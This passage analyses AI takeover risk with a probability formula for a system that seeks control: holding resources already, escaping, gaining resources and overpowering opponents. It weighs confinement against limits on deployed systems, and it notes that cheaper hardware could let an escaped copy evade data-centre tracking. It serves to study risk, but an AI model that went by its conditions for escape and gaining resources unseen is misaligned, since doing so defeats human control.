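A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on deployment. For a system that wants to take control, let *d* be the chance that it already commands enough resources with its owner's permission. If it doesn't, let *e* be the chance that it escapes and *g* the chance that it then gains enough. Let *o* be the chance that those resources let it overpower the people who oppose it. The chance of a takeover is

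(*d* + (1 − *d*) *e* *g*) *o*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 80%, *g* is 25% and *o* is 10%. If no system has enough resources to begin with, so that *d* is 0, the chance of a takeover is 2%. Better confinement that halves the chance of escape reduces the chance of a takeover to 1%, and so does halving the chance of gaining resources afterwards. If *d* is 50%, the chance of a takeover is 6%, and halving the chance of escape reduces it only to 5.5%, because confinement does little against a system that doesn't need to escape. Limits on what deployed systems may spend and control would help more, as would anything that made people better able to resist.

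The formula leaves out an owner's power to switch off a deployed system, which would make that system less likely to succeed than an escaped one with the same resources. But it shows when each side is right. Vinge's concern with confinement is justified if a system can keep most of its ability on modest hardware, can earn or steal more before anyone reacts, and is clearly better than the AI systems others could use against it. The critics are right if the system's ability depends on a large data centre, several rivals have comparable systems, and its plans require construction or experiments that take years and are hard to hide.

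Those conditions may change as software improves. If better algorithms keep cutting the hardware needed for a given task to a third each year, a system that needs 1,000 chips today could run on one or two in six years. An escaped copy could then keep abilities it would lose today, and tracking large data centres would no longer be enough to find it. But its opponents would benefit from the same progress and could run far more capable systems in the data centres they still controlled.
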